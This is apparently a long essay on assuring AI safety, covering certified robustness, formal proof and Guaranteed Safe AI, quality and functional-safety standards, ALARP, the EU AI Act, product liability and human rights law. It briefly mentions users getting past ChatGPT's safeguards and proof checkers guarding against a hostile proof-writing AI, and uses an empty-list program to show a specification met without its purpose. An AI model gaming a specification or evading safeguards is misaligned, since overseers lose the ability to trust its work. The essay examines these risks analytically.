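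For larger networks, developers can combine proof with sampling. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues analysed a classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an input and gives the most common answer. If noise with standard deviation σ leaves the answer unchanged with a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, no change to the input with a Euclidean length below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the majority answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the limit is 0.58 when each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, that is fewer than 3 steps out of 255 for each. The formula is a theorem, but developers have to estimate p from samples, so the certificate holds only at a stated confidence level.

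Mathematical proof is still mostly impractical for language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the main verification methods work only on small networks so far, though it expects proofs of individual properties to become feasible for models with billions of parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether tiny changes to the numbers inside GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, could alter the next word or word fragment it predicts. For changes of at most 0.002, the researchers certified that the prediction would stay the same in 40% of 50 samples. A smaller safety margin raised this to 54% but was not always enough to prevent wrong certificates. The larger margin used for the 40% result was checked only by sampling, so that result is strong evidence but not a strict proof. Each certificate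 also covers only one prediction, whereas a chatbot makes hundreds of them in a single answer.

### From outputs to outcomes

All these proofs cover a network's outputs, not their effects. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending guarantees to those effects. This requires a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within the model, or gives a reliable limit on the probability that it does not.

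Advocates of mathematical proof consider testing inadequate for dangerous systems because attackers look for inputs that the testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. The advocates also cite bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s, before a better theory of structures brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but some bridges still fail, and engineers achieved the lower rate largely through better calculations and safety margins, without formally proving that particular bridges would stand.

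The proposal covers tasks of very different difficulty. In one, an AI system translates programs from one programming language into another. The specification requires both versions to behave alike and the new one to lack certain security flaws, and the world model describes the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. In another, a medical assistant must "precisely diagnose diseases" from a patient's symptoms, and the world model includes a model of the human body. If two patients with identical symptoms can have different diseases, no system can meet that specification.

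### What could be wrong with the model

A proof about outcomes fails if reality departs from the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified computer systems that attackers broke by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs had not covered. Their reply is to include uncertainty in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe within it for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

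(1 − ε)^n

A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 96.5% chance of a safe hour. The figure is pessimistic, since most errors in a model would not cause an accident. The more serious difficulty is that the proof does not supply ε, which must be estimated from observations. By the 3/n rule, supporting a value of one in a million takes 3 million independent steps without a modelling error.

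Another reply is to model people cautiously. Engineers don't need to predict what a pedestrian will do if they can prove the car safe for every movement a pedestrian might make. This avoids false assumptions about people, but it can make the car useless. Suppose someone stands one metre from the lane and could move into it at 3 metres per second. They could get there in a third of a second, and a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop in that time only from about 8 km/h or less. A car that had to be able to stop for every such person would have to drive about that slowly past every busy pavement.

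Even a perfect model needs information about the state of the world at the start. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics. They would infer such facts from data and make cautious allowances for what remains unknown. That is sensible, but the guarantee again rests partly on statistics.

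Dalrymple and colleagues' boldest reply is that AI systems can seriously threaten humanity only if they can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require accurate world models to be possible. But people may not be able to inspect an accurate model. A chess program can predict the consequences of a move very well using billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves rank a trained simulator that nobody can inspect near the bottom of their scale of world models.

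### Why harm is hard to specify

Suppose a developer wants to guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. The developer could substitute a rule that is easier to check, such as a ban on stating lethal doses of medicines, but this would also block a warning to a worried parent. A system that optimises for a substitute may also satisfy it without achieving its purpose, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

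Dalrymple and colleagues respond that nearly every approach to AI safety needs some formal statement of what the system should do. However, a developer who trains a chatbot on people's ratings can start with a rough target and correct it later, whereas a guarantee against harm covers only what its definition counts as harm.

Narrower properties are easier to specify. Proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot produce certain pathogens requires a list of forbidden sequences, not a definition of harm. The proof would cover the sequences on the list but not a dangerous one missing from it. Engineers can also specify the behaviour of a whole system when they can't specify that of its parts. For example, they can require that a car not hit anyone, even though nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. To prove that the car obeys this rule, they still have to make assumptions about how often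 its cameras miss people.

### Proofs about small parts

Developers can sometimes replace part of a network with ordinary code that they can verify. Parts that follow rules of calculation are better candidates for this than parts that handle perception. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* illustrates the limits with the example of a physicist who could program a method for steering a rocket but not the method she uses to recognise her mother.

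They can also leave the network unchanged and add a filter like the one Melo and colleagues propose. *Towards Responsible AI* develops such filters, called shields, to prevent collisions in simulated driving and to limit differences between groups over a series of decisions. Suppose a bank decides on 50 loan applications from each of two groups, and the approval rates may differ by at most 10 percentage points. If the bank has approved 30 applicants from the first group and 24 from the second, and only one applicant from the second group is left, the shield has to approve that applicant regardless of merit. The guarantee covers the difference in group rates and does not ensure that any individual decision is correct.

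Public funding has also shifted towards narrower targets. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up its Safeguarded AI programme to put Dalrymple's ideas into practice. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million for a single team to lead the machine learning work. According to an interview published by ARIA (2025), the agency abandoned the selection of that team and expanded its planned mathematical toolkit beyond the control of physical systems to areas such as software and hardware verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* now envisages "fleets of AI agents" that produce formally verified products, and its *Safeguarded AI* page names cybersecurity as the main application.

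ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of frontier AI, so the change doesn't show that the original plan was impossible. But proving that an AI system's code is secure achieves less than proving that the system itself is safe. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports a ranking by more than 20 leaders and experts in which formal verification came ninth in importance. These security experts also wanted narrower proofs, which would rule out particular dangerous actions, such as copying data out of a system without permission.

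### When AI writes the proofs

Formal proof used to be too expensive for most software. The original proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Researchers are also applying these systems to software, including seL4 in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026). Proofs that only a few specialists could write are becoming much cheaper, so makers can consider them for components that they would previously only have tested.

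Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because a correct checker will reject any false step, even if the AI is careless or hostile. The checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, which is much easier than finding the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker.

AI can also write the verification tools. Stanley Bak, an organiser of the verification competition, and Doug Wehbe used Anthropic's Claude to build a tool called vibecheck in two months. It came a close second to α,β-CROWN and gave no incorrect results. These results are impressive, but they come from testing and don't prove that the tool is correct. Unless vibecheck supplies proofs that a separate program can check, its users have to trust a large program that an AI wrote.

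Even if proofs become easier to produce, no prover can show that the traffic sign readers are robust in the 36 cases where the verifier found a counterexample. A true claim about a large network may also have no proof short enough to be practical. Easier proofs are therefore likely to help most with conventional code and with systems that developers design with proof in mind.

A checker also accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement. Suppose a hospital asks an AI to write a program that sorts waiting patients by urgency score, and to prove that the list is always in the right order. A program that returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list is never out of order. To rule this out, the hospital has to specify that the list contains exactly the patients who were waiting. Even then, the proof does not show that the scores identify the people who most need a doctor,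 and the staff may have expectations that they never thought to write down.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help with specifications too, for instance by finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results. It might show the hospital that two sorting rules agree except when a feverish child arrives just before an adult with mild chest pain. The doctors would still have to decide which patient to see first.

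## Product quality and acceptable remaining risk

Since neither tests nor proofs can rule out every failure, engineers judge a product by whether its residual risk, the risk that remains after all protective measures, is acceptable for the intended use. Their conclusion can depend on who makes the judgement and the criteria they use.

### Quality as a matter of degree

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC publish quality models that list the properties makers and buyers should consider when judging a product. ISO/IEC 25010, the model for software, defines quality as the degree to which a system satisfies the stated and implied needs of its stakeholders. Its 2023 edition divides product quality into nine characteristics, including reliability, security and safety. The 2011 edition also listed "freedom from risk" and treated it as a matter of degree, defining it as how much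 a product reduces risks to life, health, the environment and people's economic position.

ISO and IEC added a model for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, in 2023. It includes properties such as robustness, transparency and an operator's ability to intervene. It also keeps correctness from the software model, with a note that machine learning systems do not usually give correct results in all circumstances. Neither model sets minimum scores. A hospital can use them to decide what to ask about an image reader, such as how well it handles blurred scans, but the hospital and the maker still have to agree on how many errors are acceptable. Because quality includes implied needs, a maker cannot establish it from the contract alone. Shaw found the same difficulty with specifications.

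The *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023), a voluntary guide from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), connects the quality of a whole product to the work of its developers. Quality in use is what the end user gets from the product, such as a self-driving car's ability to avoid collisions in all conditions in which people can drive. This depends on the external quality of the car's components, such as one component's ability to recognise objects in any weather and at any time of day. Developers achieve external quality through internal quality, which includes making sure that the training data cover those conditions.

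AIST names five external qualities (safety, performance, fairness, privacy and security) and nine internal ones, such as the coverage of the data and the stability of the trained model. The external qualities can conflict. For example, training a model on many dangerous cases may make it better at avoiding danger but less accurate elsewhere. If a protective device works less well for women than for men, AIST classifies the problem as a lack of safety rather than unfairness, because a maker could otherwise fix the unfairness by making the device worse for men.

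Safety has seven levels from 0 to 4, including two fractional levels near the bottom. The required level depends on how bad the damage could be and whether people can prevent it. A component that could cause considerable economic damage needs level 2 if nobody can avert the damage, level 1 if human oversight can, and only level 0.2 if a person always has to check the output or operate the system by hand. Lowering the level is reasonable if the checks work. But if a clerk who approves 500 outputs a day catches one error in ten, the check removes little of the risk, even though it has lowered the required level.

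AIST considers it impractical to strictly guarantee that learned components always operate safely, so makers often have to rely on conventional software around them for safety. It also assumes that developers usually cannot measure external quality satisfactorily with a number, so they show they have reached a level by assessing the internal qualities. This makes the levels usable, but a component can perform badly despite careful data design. A high level is better evidence of the care developers took than of how often the component will fail. AIST has since published a fourth edition in Japanese.

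### Targets for rare failures

AIST's top four safety levels correspond to those of IEC 61508, the basic standard for functional safety. The standard covers electrical and electronic equipment that has to work to keep people safe, such as an emergency stop. The table shows the range of failure rates permitted at each level. The last column uses the 3/n rule to show how long a continuous function would have to run without failure to establish, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is within the upper limit of that range.

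| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for rarely used functions | Dangerous failures per hour, for continuous functions | Clean running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

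Engineers can work out the level from the risk they are prepared to accept. Suppose a factory press without protection would kill a worker once in 20 years, and the factory accepts one death in 10,000 years. The protective device may then fail in at most one in 500 dangerous situations, so it needs level 2. IEC 61508 does not supply the figure of 10,000 years, so somebody has to choose it.

The failure rates apply to hardware, which fails at random as parts age. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard instead prescribes development and checking methods that become stricter with each level. A level 3 label on a program therefore doesn't mean that anyone has measured its failure rate. Many of the prescribed methods have no obvious counterpart for a neural network. An engineer can review a line of code against a requirement, for example, but not one of a million trained numbers.

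Makers often avoid the problem by having a simpler component meet the strict target. A learned system may steer a robot arm if a conventional switch cuts the power whenever someone opens the cage. This approach is much harder to apply to a driverless car, which shares the street with the people it could hurt and has to recognise them before it can stop for them.

### As low as reasonably practicable

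When a risk already meets its target, a maker must still decide whether to reduce it further. British safety law requires makers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A maker can refuse a further precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

Suppose a warning about blurred scans would save one life while an image reader is in use, and the authorities value preventing a death at £2 million. If the warning costs £1 million, it is clearly worth adding. If it costs £6 million, an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject it, but under ALARP the maker probably has to add it, because three times the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. If it costs £400 million, the maker can leave it out. British law sets no fixed multiple at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed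 AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) reports that some practitioners permit a larger disproportion as the risk increases, so makers have to spend more per life saved on the gravest dangers.

ALARP usually applies between two limits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a risk of death above about one in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public in nearly all circumstances, and a risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP. The principle therefore does not guarantee any particular level of safety. Two products can both satisfy it even though one is fifty times as dangerous as the other, if nobody knows an affordable way to make the more dangerous one safer. Its requirements also change over time, since a precaution that was once too expensive may become cheap.

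The European Commission has tried a stricter rule for medical devices. In 2010 it objected to a standard that let makers weigh costs when reducing risks. ISO then clarified that makers in Europe had to reduce all risks as far as possible, "without there being room for economic considerations". Fraser and Bello y Villarino recount that the organisations that certify devices complained they no longer knew when makers should stop reducing risks. Some consultants told their clients to put any economic analysis in a separate document. Makers can always add one more precaution, so they all stop somewhere, and a rule that ignores cost gives them a reason to hide why they stopped where they did.

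### What the AI Act requires

Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those they cannot eliminate. They must also give the organisations that use the system the necessary information and training. Article 9 also requires providers to test the system against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit its purpose.

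Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. Neither article sets a numerical threshold. Both imply that some errors will remain, as does recital 75, which refers to preventing or minimising undesirable behaviour.

The wording of Article 9 is a compromise. The Commission's 2021 draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", the phrase that had caused the trouble with medical devices. Parliament wanted residual risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and risks reduced as far as technically feasible, with experts and outsiders involved where relevant. The final text of Article 9(5) includes technical feasibility but omits the word "reasonably" and the involvement of outsiders. Other paragraphs of Article 9 limit the duty to risks that providers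 can reasonably reduce through design or information, and call for an appropriate balance between measures.

Article 9 can therefore be read as a form of ALARP. On this reading, a provider need not adopt a technically feasible precaution that would be very expensive and achieve almost nothing. What counts as feasible also depends on the state of the art, so a bias that nobody could remove in 2027 might stop being acceptable once a good method exists. I expect most regulators would prefer this reading, because the literal one sets no point at which a provider may stop reducing risk.

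The high-risk duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The main reasons it gives are late standards and late national authorities. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves Articles 9 and 15 unchanged, though the Commission may limit them for products whose own safety laws already protect people equally well. The law professor Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That description is fair for acceptable risk, because the changes give providers more time but do not clarify what "acceptable" means.

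Some systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A provider might therefore keep selling an old model when a redesigned one would be safer.

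Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general terms into requirements providers can check. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first such standard in July 2026, and it was still the only one in October. It covers how a provider organises its work to manage quality, but does not set how often a product may fail. The standard on risk management is still a draft, which German experts and companies could comment on until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Providers have to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

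### Who may call a risk acceptable

For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider carries out the official assessment itself. The company that profits from a sale therefore sets the criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether its product meets them. Regulators can intervene later, but the law sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk, so they will have to dispute the company's judgement without one.

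Fraser and Bello y Villarino anticipated this problem. They favour a test of reasonableness, borrowed from the law of negligence, which weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of precautions and their effect on the product's usefulness. To illustrate the effect on usefulness, they give the example of a 5 km/h speed limit, which would prevent many accidents but make cars nearly useless. They acknowledge the strong objection that engineers have no special authority to weigh such values, and that companies will tend to resolve doubts in favour of lower costs.

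Fraser and Bello y Villarino reply that a rule that sounds strict still requires these judgements. If providers must reduce risks "as far as possible" given the state of the art, when they can stop depends on standards committees and on what large companies usually do. Committee members come mostly from industry and have little experience with human rights. Company practice can change for commercial reasons, as when Google announced in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted from AI in response to competition from OpenAI. Fraser and Bello y Villarino would keep the test of reasonableness but resolve uncertainty in favour of caution, consult the people affected and have regulators guide the judgement.

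Little of this has happened so far. The draft standard at least doesn't have a committee decide how much risk society should bear, but it leaves that decision to the provider. The guidelines that the Commission must issue on Articles 8 to 15 could still narrow the provider's discretion, for example by describing residual risks that no provider may call acceptable.

*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding test for robots that keep learning after their release. It argues that nobody can align such robots fully with human values, because people disagree about values and change them, and because developers can't encode every exception. Even so, it considers the remaining risk acceptable only if the risk is limited, someone can justify it publicly, and the judgement stays open to revision.

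A playground illustrates the three conditions. Soft ground and low climbing frames limit the harm from a fall. To justify the remaining risk, the builders also have to consider which children are most likely to be hurt and whether further precautions would have been reasonable. The judgement also has to stay open to revision, because with hotter summers, children have burned themselves on equipment that used to be safe.

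Judging whether a risk is limited enough takes more than multiplying its probability by its severity. Van Lier and colleagues would tolerate a fairly frequent failure if its effects are contained and easy to repair, but not a catastrophic or irreversible one merely because it is unlikely. The justification condition addresses a weakness of ALARP, which can allow a small risk even if it falls entirely on workers who had no say. People may also accept a product only because they lack information or alternatives, so good sales do not show that its risks are acceptable.

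These conditions are useful, but they do not specify who decides. "Publicly justified" could mean that a company publishes its reasons, that a regulator approves them or that the affected people agree, and these are very different safeguards. Van Lier and colleagues also want to introduce robots step by step, as a social experiment that the organisers can stop. This would reveal problems early, but people who meet a robot in the street at that stage have not volunteered to take part.

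The condition of revision is easier to apply. California's order against Waymo, for example, withdrew permission for freeways after new evidence but left the cars on city streets. Revision requires an authority that receives incident reports and can withdraw permission. It also works better for a fleet that one company controls than for a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Safer than the human it replaces

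One popular view is that a system is good enough if it causes less harm than the person who would otherwise do the job, which avoids having to set an absolute level of acceptable risk. The argument for this view is strong. If human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some region and driverless cars would kill 500, each year of waiting for a perfect car means 500 more deaths. Fraser and Bello y Villarino make a related point when they warn against raising the cost of systems that would improve safety or rights relative to the status quo.

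Whether an automated car is safer than a human driver depends on which human drivers it is compared with. Waymo compares its cars with the average driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 sets a higher bar. Its safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. This is a better standard for a licence, because the average includes drunk drivers, whom the state would not knowingly license. However, nobody has the mileage data to measure directly how safe careful and competent drivers are.

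Total deaths can also fall while the risk to some people rises. Suppose human drivers kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by half, but pedestrians, who don't benefit from a more comfortable ride, would face a 50% higher risk. Driverless cars would still meet the human benchmark. Under van Lier and colleagues' conditions, the maker would also have to explain why pedestrians should bear the extra risk and whether it could have protected them better.

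Automating a task also changes how often it is done. If officials investigate 1,000 families a year for benefit fraud and wrongly accuse 2% of them, they harm 20 families. A system that wrongly accuses only 1% has half the error rate, but if it is cheap enough to screen 100,000 families a year, it harms 1,000. Comparing only error rates would favour the system, even though it harms far more families.

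In other cases the benchmark is too strict. A clinic without a radiologist may be better off with an image reader that is worse than any radiologist, provided the staff know its limits. The alternative may also be better than a human working alone, such as a driver with automatic emergency braking or a doctor who uses the same AI system for a second opinion. An assessment should therefore compare the system with what would happen without it, including how often people would use each alternative and who would be harmed. Even if the system does more good than harm, its maker may not have taken every reasonable precaution. For example, if a car halves deaths but a cheap software change would halve them again, the remaining risk is not yet ALARP.

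### Liability without a guarantee

A risk that everyone considered acceptable can still injure someone, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, determines when the manufacturer has to pay compensation. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that day to write it into national law. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

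An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Liability therefore falls between a guarantee and a duty of care. A maker who took every reasonable precaution may still have to pay, but a harmful error does not by itself make a product defective.

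An image reader may miss a patient's tumour even though it finds 96% of tumours, as its maker declared. If the patient sued, a court would ask what safety the public could expect, given how the maker presented the product and how doctors would foreseeably use it. If the advertising promised reliable detection, the patient has a good case. If the instructions told doctors to examine every scan themselves, the case is weaker, though a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, the court must also consider that it failed to do so.

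A British case suggests, by analogy, that a maker could be liable for an AI system's rare errors even if nobody could have prevented them. In 2001 the High Court in London ruled under the old directive for patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood was infected but for a time had no test to find it. The judge held that the blood was still defective, because the public was entitled to expect clean blood and had not been told of the risk. The point is not settled, because in 2016 another judge of the same court, in a case about an artificial hip, thought that a court could consider whether a risk was avoidable.

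The new directive has specific rules for products that change after they are sold. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning, and a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. Makers normally escape liability if the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it comes from a software update under their control or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Releasing a better version does not by itself make the older one defective.

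Proving a defect in a neural network could be impossible for an ordinary claimant, so the directive makes it easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The maker can rebut each of these presumptions.

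The postponement of the AI Act weakens one of them. Claimants can rely on a breach of safety rules from December 2026, but Articles 9 and 15 of the Act will not be among those rules until at least a year later. They may never be among the rules for an old model that the provider is allowed to keep selling unchanged.

Makers can also defend themselves by showing that, while they controlled the product, scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is what was known in the field, not what the company knew. This defence may be hard to use for learned systems, because everyone in the field knows that image classifiers fail on unfamiliar pictures, even if nobody could have named the picture that would cause the accident. The judge in the blood case rejected the defence for a similar reason, holding that once a risk is known, being unable to find the affected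 bag does not help the producer. The defence would be more likely to succeed for a wholly new kind of failure. Member states may also exclude the defence, within limits, so the same accident could have different legal results in different countries.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss. It therefore protects a pedestrian hit by a driverless car, but not a loan applicant wrongly rejected by a scoring tool.

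## Human rights and the person who is harmed

In Europe, a wrongly rejected loan applicant can rely on equality law, data protection law and the human rights underlying both, instead of product liability law. A court applying these laws starts with what someone owed the applicant rather than the tool's average performance.

### What human rights law requires

The European Convention on Human Rights, the main human rights treaty in Europe, binds 46 states. People who fail in their own country's courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The EU has its own Charter of Fundamental Rights. Both the Convention and the Charter mainly bind public authorities. A private bank doesn't breach the Convention by rejecting an applicant, but the state may breach it by failing to protect people from discrimination or the misuse of their data.

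Some rights are absolute, so no aim can justify interfering with them. In 2002 a German police officer threatened to hurt a kidnapper who would not say where he had hidden an eleven-year-old boy. The Strasbourg court ruled in 2010 that the threat violated the Convention, although the police had hoped to save the child's life.

Most of the rights that AI systems affect, including privacy and freedom of expression, are qualified. A state may interfere with them if it has a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime, and a legal basis clear enough for people to foresee how officials will use it (legality). The interference must also be proportionate, which means that it serves the aim, that no less intrusive measure is available that would work as well, and that the public benefit fairly balances the burden on the person. A roadside camera that photographs speeding cars would easily pass this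 test, but one that recorded every driver's face and kept the pictures for ten years probably would not.

States also have to protect people from one another. In *Osman v. The United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights explained how far this duty goes. Paul Paget-Lewis, a London schoolteacher, had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. In March 1988, after months of disturbing incidents that the police knew about, he shot and wounded Ahmet and killed Ahmet's father. The family argued that the police had missed several chances to stop him.

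The Court held that the authorities breach their duty if they knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life and did not do what could reasonably be expected of them. It rejected the British government's laxer rule, under which only gross negligence or wilful disregard would count. But it also refused to impose an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the police. It found that the state had not violated the right to life of the man who died, because the police had never had enough reason to believe that the family's lives were in immediate danger, searching the teacher's home might have achieved nothing, and the police had to respect the teacher's rights too.

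The duty to protect therefore requires a state to act reasonably, not to guarantee an outcome. For dangerous activities, the Court also requires suitable safety rules. It ruled against Turkey in 2004 because the authorities had not acted on an expert warning about methane at an Istanbul rubbish tip, where an explosion later killed 39 people. By analogy, a state does not have to guarantee that driverless cars never kill anyone, but it might well breach its duty if its regulator did nothing after receiving reports that a driving system failed to detect children at dusk.

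Finally, people with an arguable complaint must have an effective remedy, which means a way to have the complaint decided and to get redress if it is upheld. The Osmans won on a related right, access to a court. The English courts had dismissed their negligence claim without a full hearing because the police were largely immune from such claims. The Strasbourg court awarded the two surviving applicants £10,000 each for this, but retreated from its reasoning in 2001. When a decision is automated, the first obstacle to a remedy is often that people do not know a system was involved.

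### The argument from individual claims

Critics of risk-based regulation argue against accepting any residual risk to rights. They say that rights belong to each person separately, while risk management offsets one person's loss against other people's gains. They conclude that a low failure rate cannot justify violating anyone's rights.

The premise about rights is correct. *The EU AI Act*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, says that "Thinking in human rights is always thinking in cases". But other people's interests can still count. The Convention's article on privacy lists the economic well-being of the country and the rights of others among the reasons for limiting privacy.

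Courts resist simply adding up effects on different people, and this can work against the critics. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal weighed police use of facial recognition in the streets of Cardiff against the privacy of passers-by. It considered the effect on each of them negligible, and held that a negligible effect does not become weightier because it happens to many people. The police had scanned an estimated 500,000 faces, and a risk manager who multiplied a small harm by that number would have given the passers-by's privacy more weight than the court did.

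The premise about risk management is true only of its simplest form, which multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results across everyone. Other forms limit the risk any one person bears, as the British limit for intolerable risks does. Some decisions also involve no trade-off between people when they are made. If an image reader lowers every patient's chance of a missed tumour from 6% to 4%, every patient has reason to want it, including those whose tumours it will miss. The premise is much more convincing where some people bear the errors and others gain, as with benefit claimants and taxpayers.

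The conclusion is true, but only because of what "violation" means. A court calls an interference with a qualified right a violation only if it finds the interference unjustified, so nothing can justify a violation. Failure rates are relevant to the disputed question of which errors are violations. A police force that buys a well-tested system and checks each alert has probably acted reasonably even if an officer occasionally stops the wrong person, but a force acts unreasonably if it knows most alerts are false and arrests people without checking.

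The argument still shows that a low failure rate is a limited defence. It can't excuse the breach of an absolute right, replace a missing legal basis, or cancel anyone's claim to a benefit that an office has wrongly refused.

### 485 honest applicants

Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications for a benefit, and 3% of them are wrongful. A system flags 80% of the wrongful applications and 5% of the legitimate ones.

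| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful applications | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Rightful applications | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 725 | 9,275 | 10,000 |

The system classifies 94.6% of applications correctly, but two thirds of the people it flags did nothing wrong. Honest applicants outnumber the others by 32 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them affects many people. If the developers halved the false positive rate, about half of those flagged would still be honest. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a system that never flagged anyone would be 97% accurate.

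An office that looked only at total costs and benefits might be satisfied. If it saves €5,000 on each wrongful application it catches and spends €200 on each investigation, it saves €1.2 million in total and spends €145,000. Even if it counts €1,000 for the distress of each honest applicant it investigates, it still comes out €570,000 ahead.

The harm to people's human rights depends largely on what the office does after flagging them, even if the error rates are the same. If an official reads the file within a week and the benefit arrives on time, the 485 people have lost little. If the office stops their payments until they prove their innocence, some may be unable to pay the rent, and the €570,000 does not help them. A court would also ask whether the law authorised the system, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, and whether applicants could find out about the flag and contest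 it.

The Court of Justice of the EU accepted an even larger share of false alarms than in this example when it reviewed a law requiring automated checks on air passengers' data in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). By the European Commission's figures, five out of six people the checks identified were false matches. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* argues that this error rate alone shows the method is unsuitable. The judges allowed the checks, but limited them to what is strictly necessary and required officials to review every match by hand. They also excluded self-learning systems that change their criteria without human review.

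A high share of false alarms is tolerable if a quick review clears innocent travellers before anything happens to them. But EDRi (a network of digital rights groups) is right to distrust the review, because an official who dismisses false matches all day may become careless about a real one or start to assume that the computer is right.

### Two legal traditions in one law

Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, warn that product safety law and fundamental rights law are built so differently that an act combining them may not work unless it allows for this. Part of the reason, they argue, is that institutions tend to keep working in familiar ways and the choice of legal framework affects which problems regulators notice.

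The EU had a practical reason to choose product law. It can legislate only where its member states have given it the power. It can legislate to remove barriers to trade within the single market, but protecting fundamental rights is not by itself a sufficient legal basis. Lawmakers therefore wrote the AI Act largely as a law about products that companies sell across borders.

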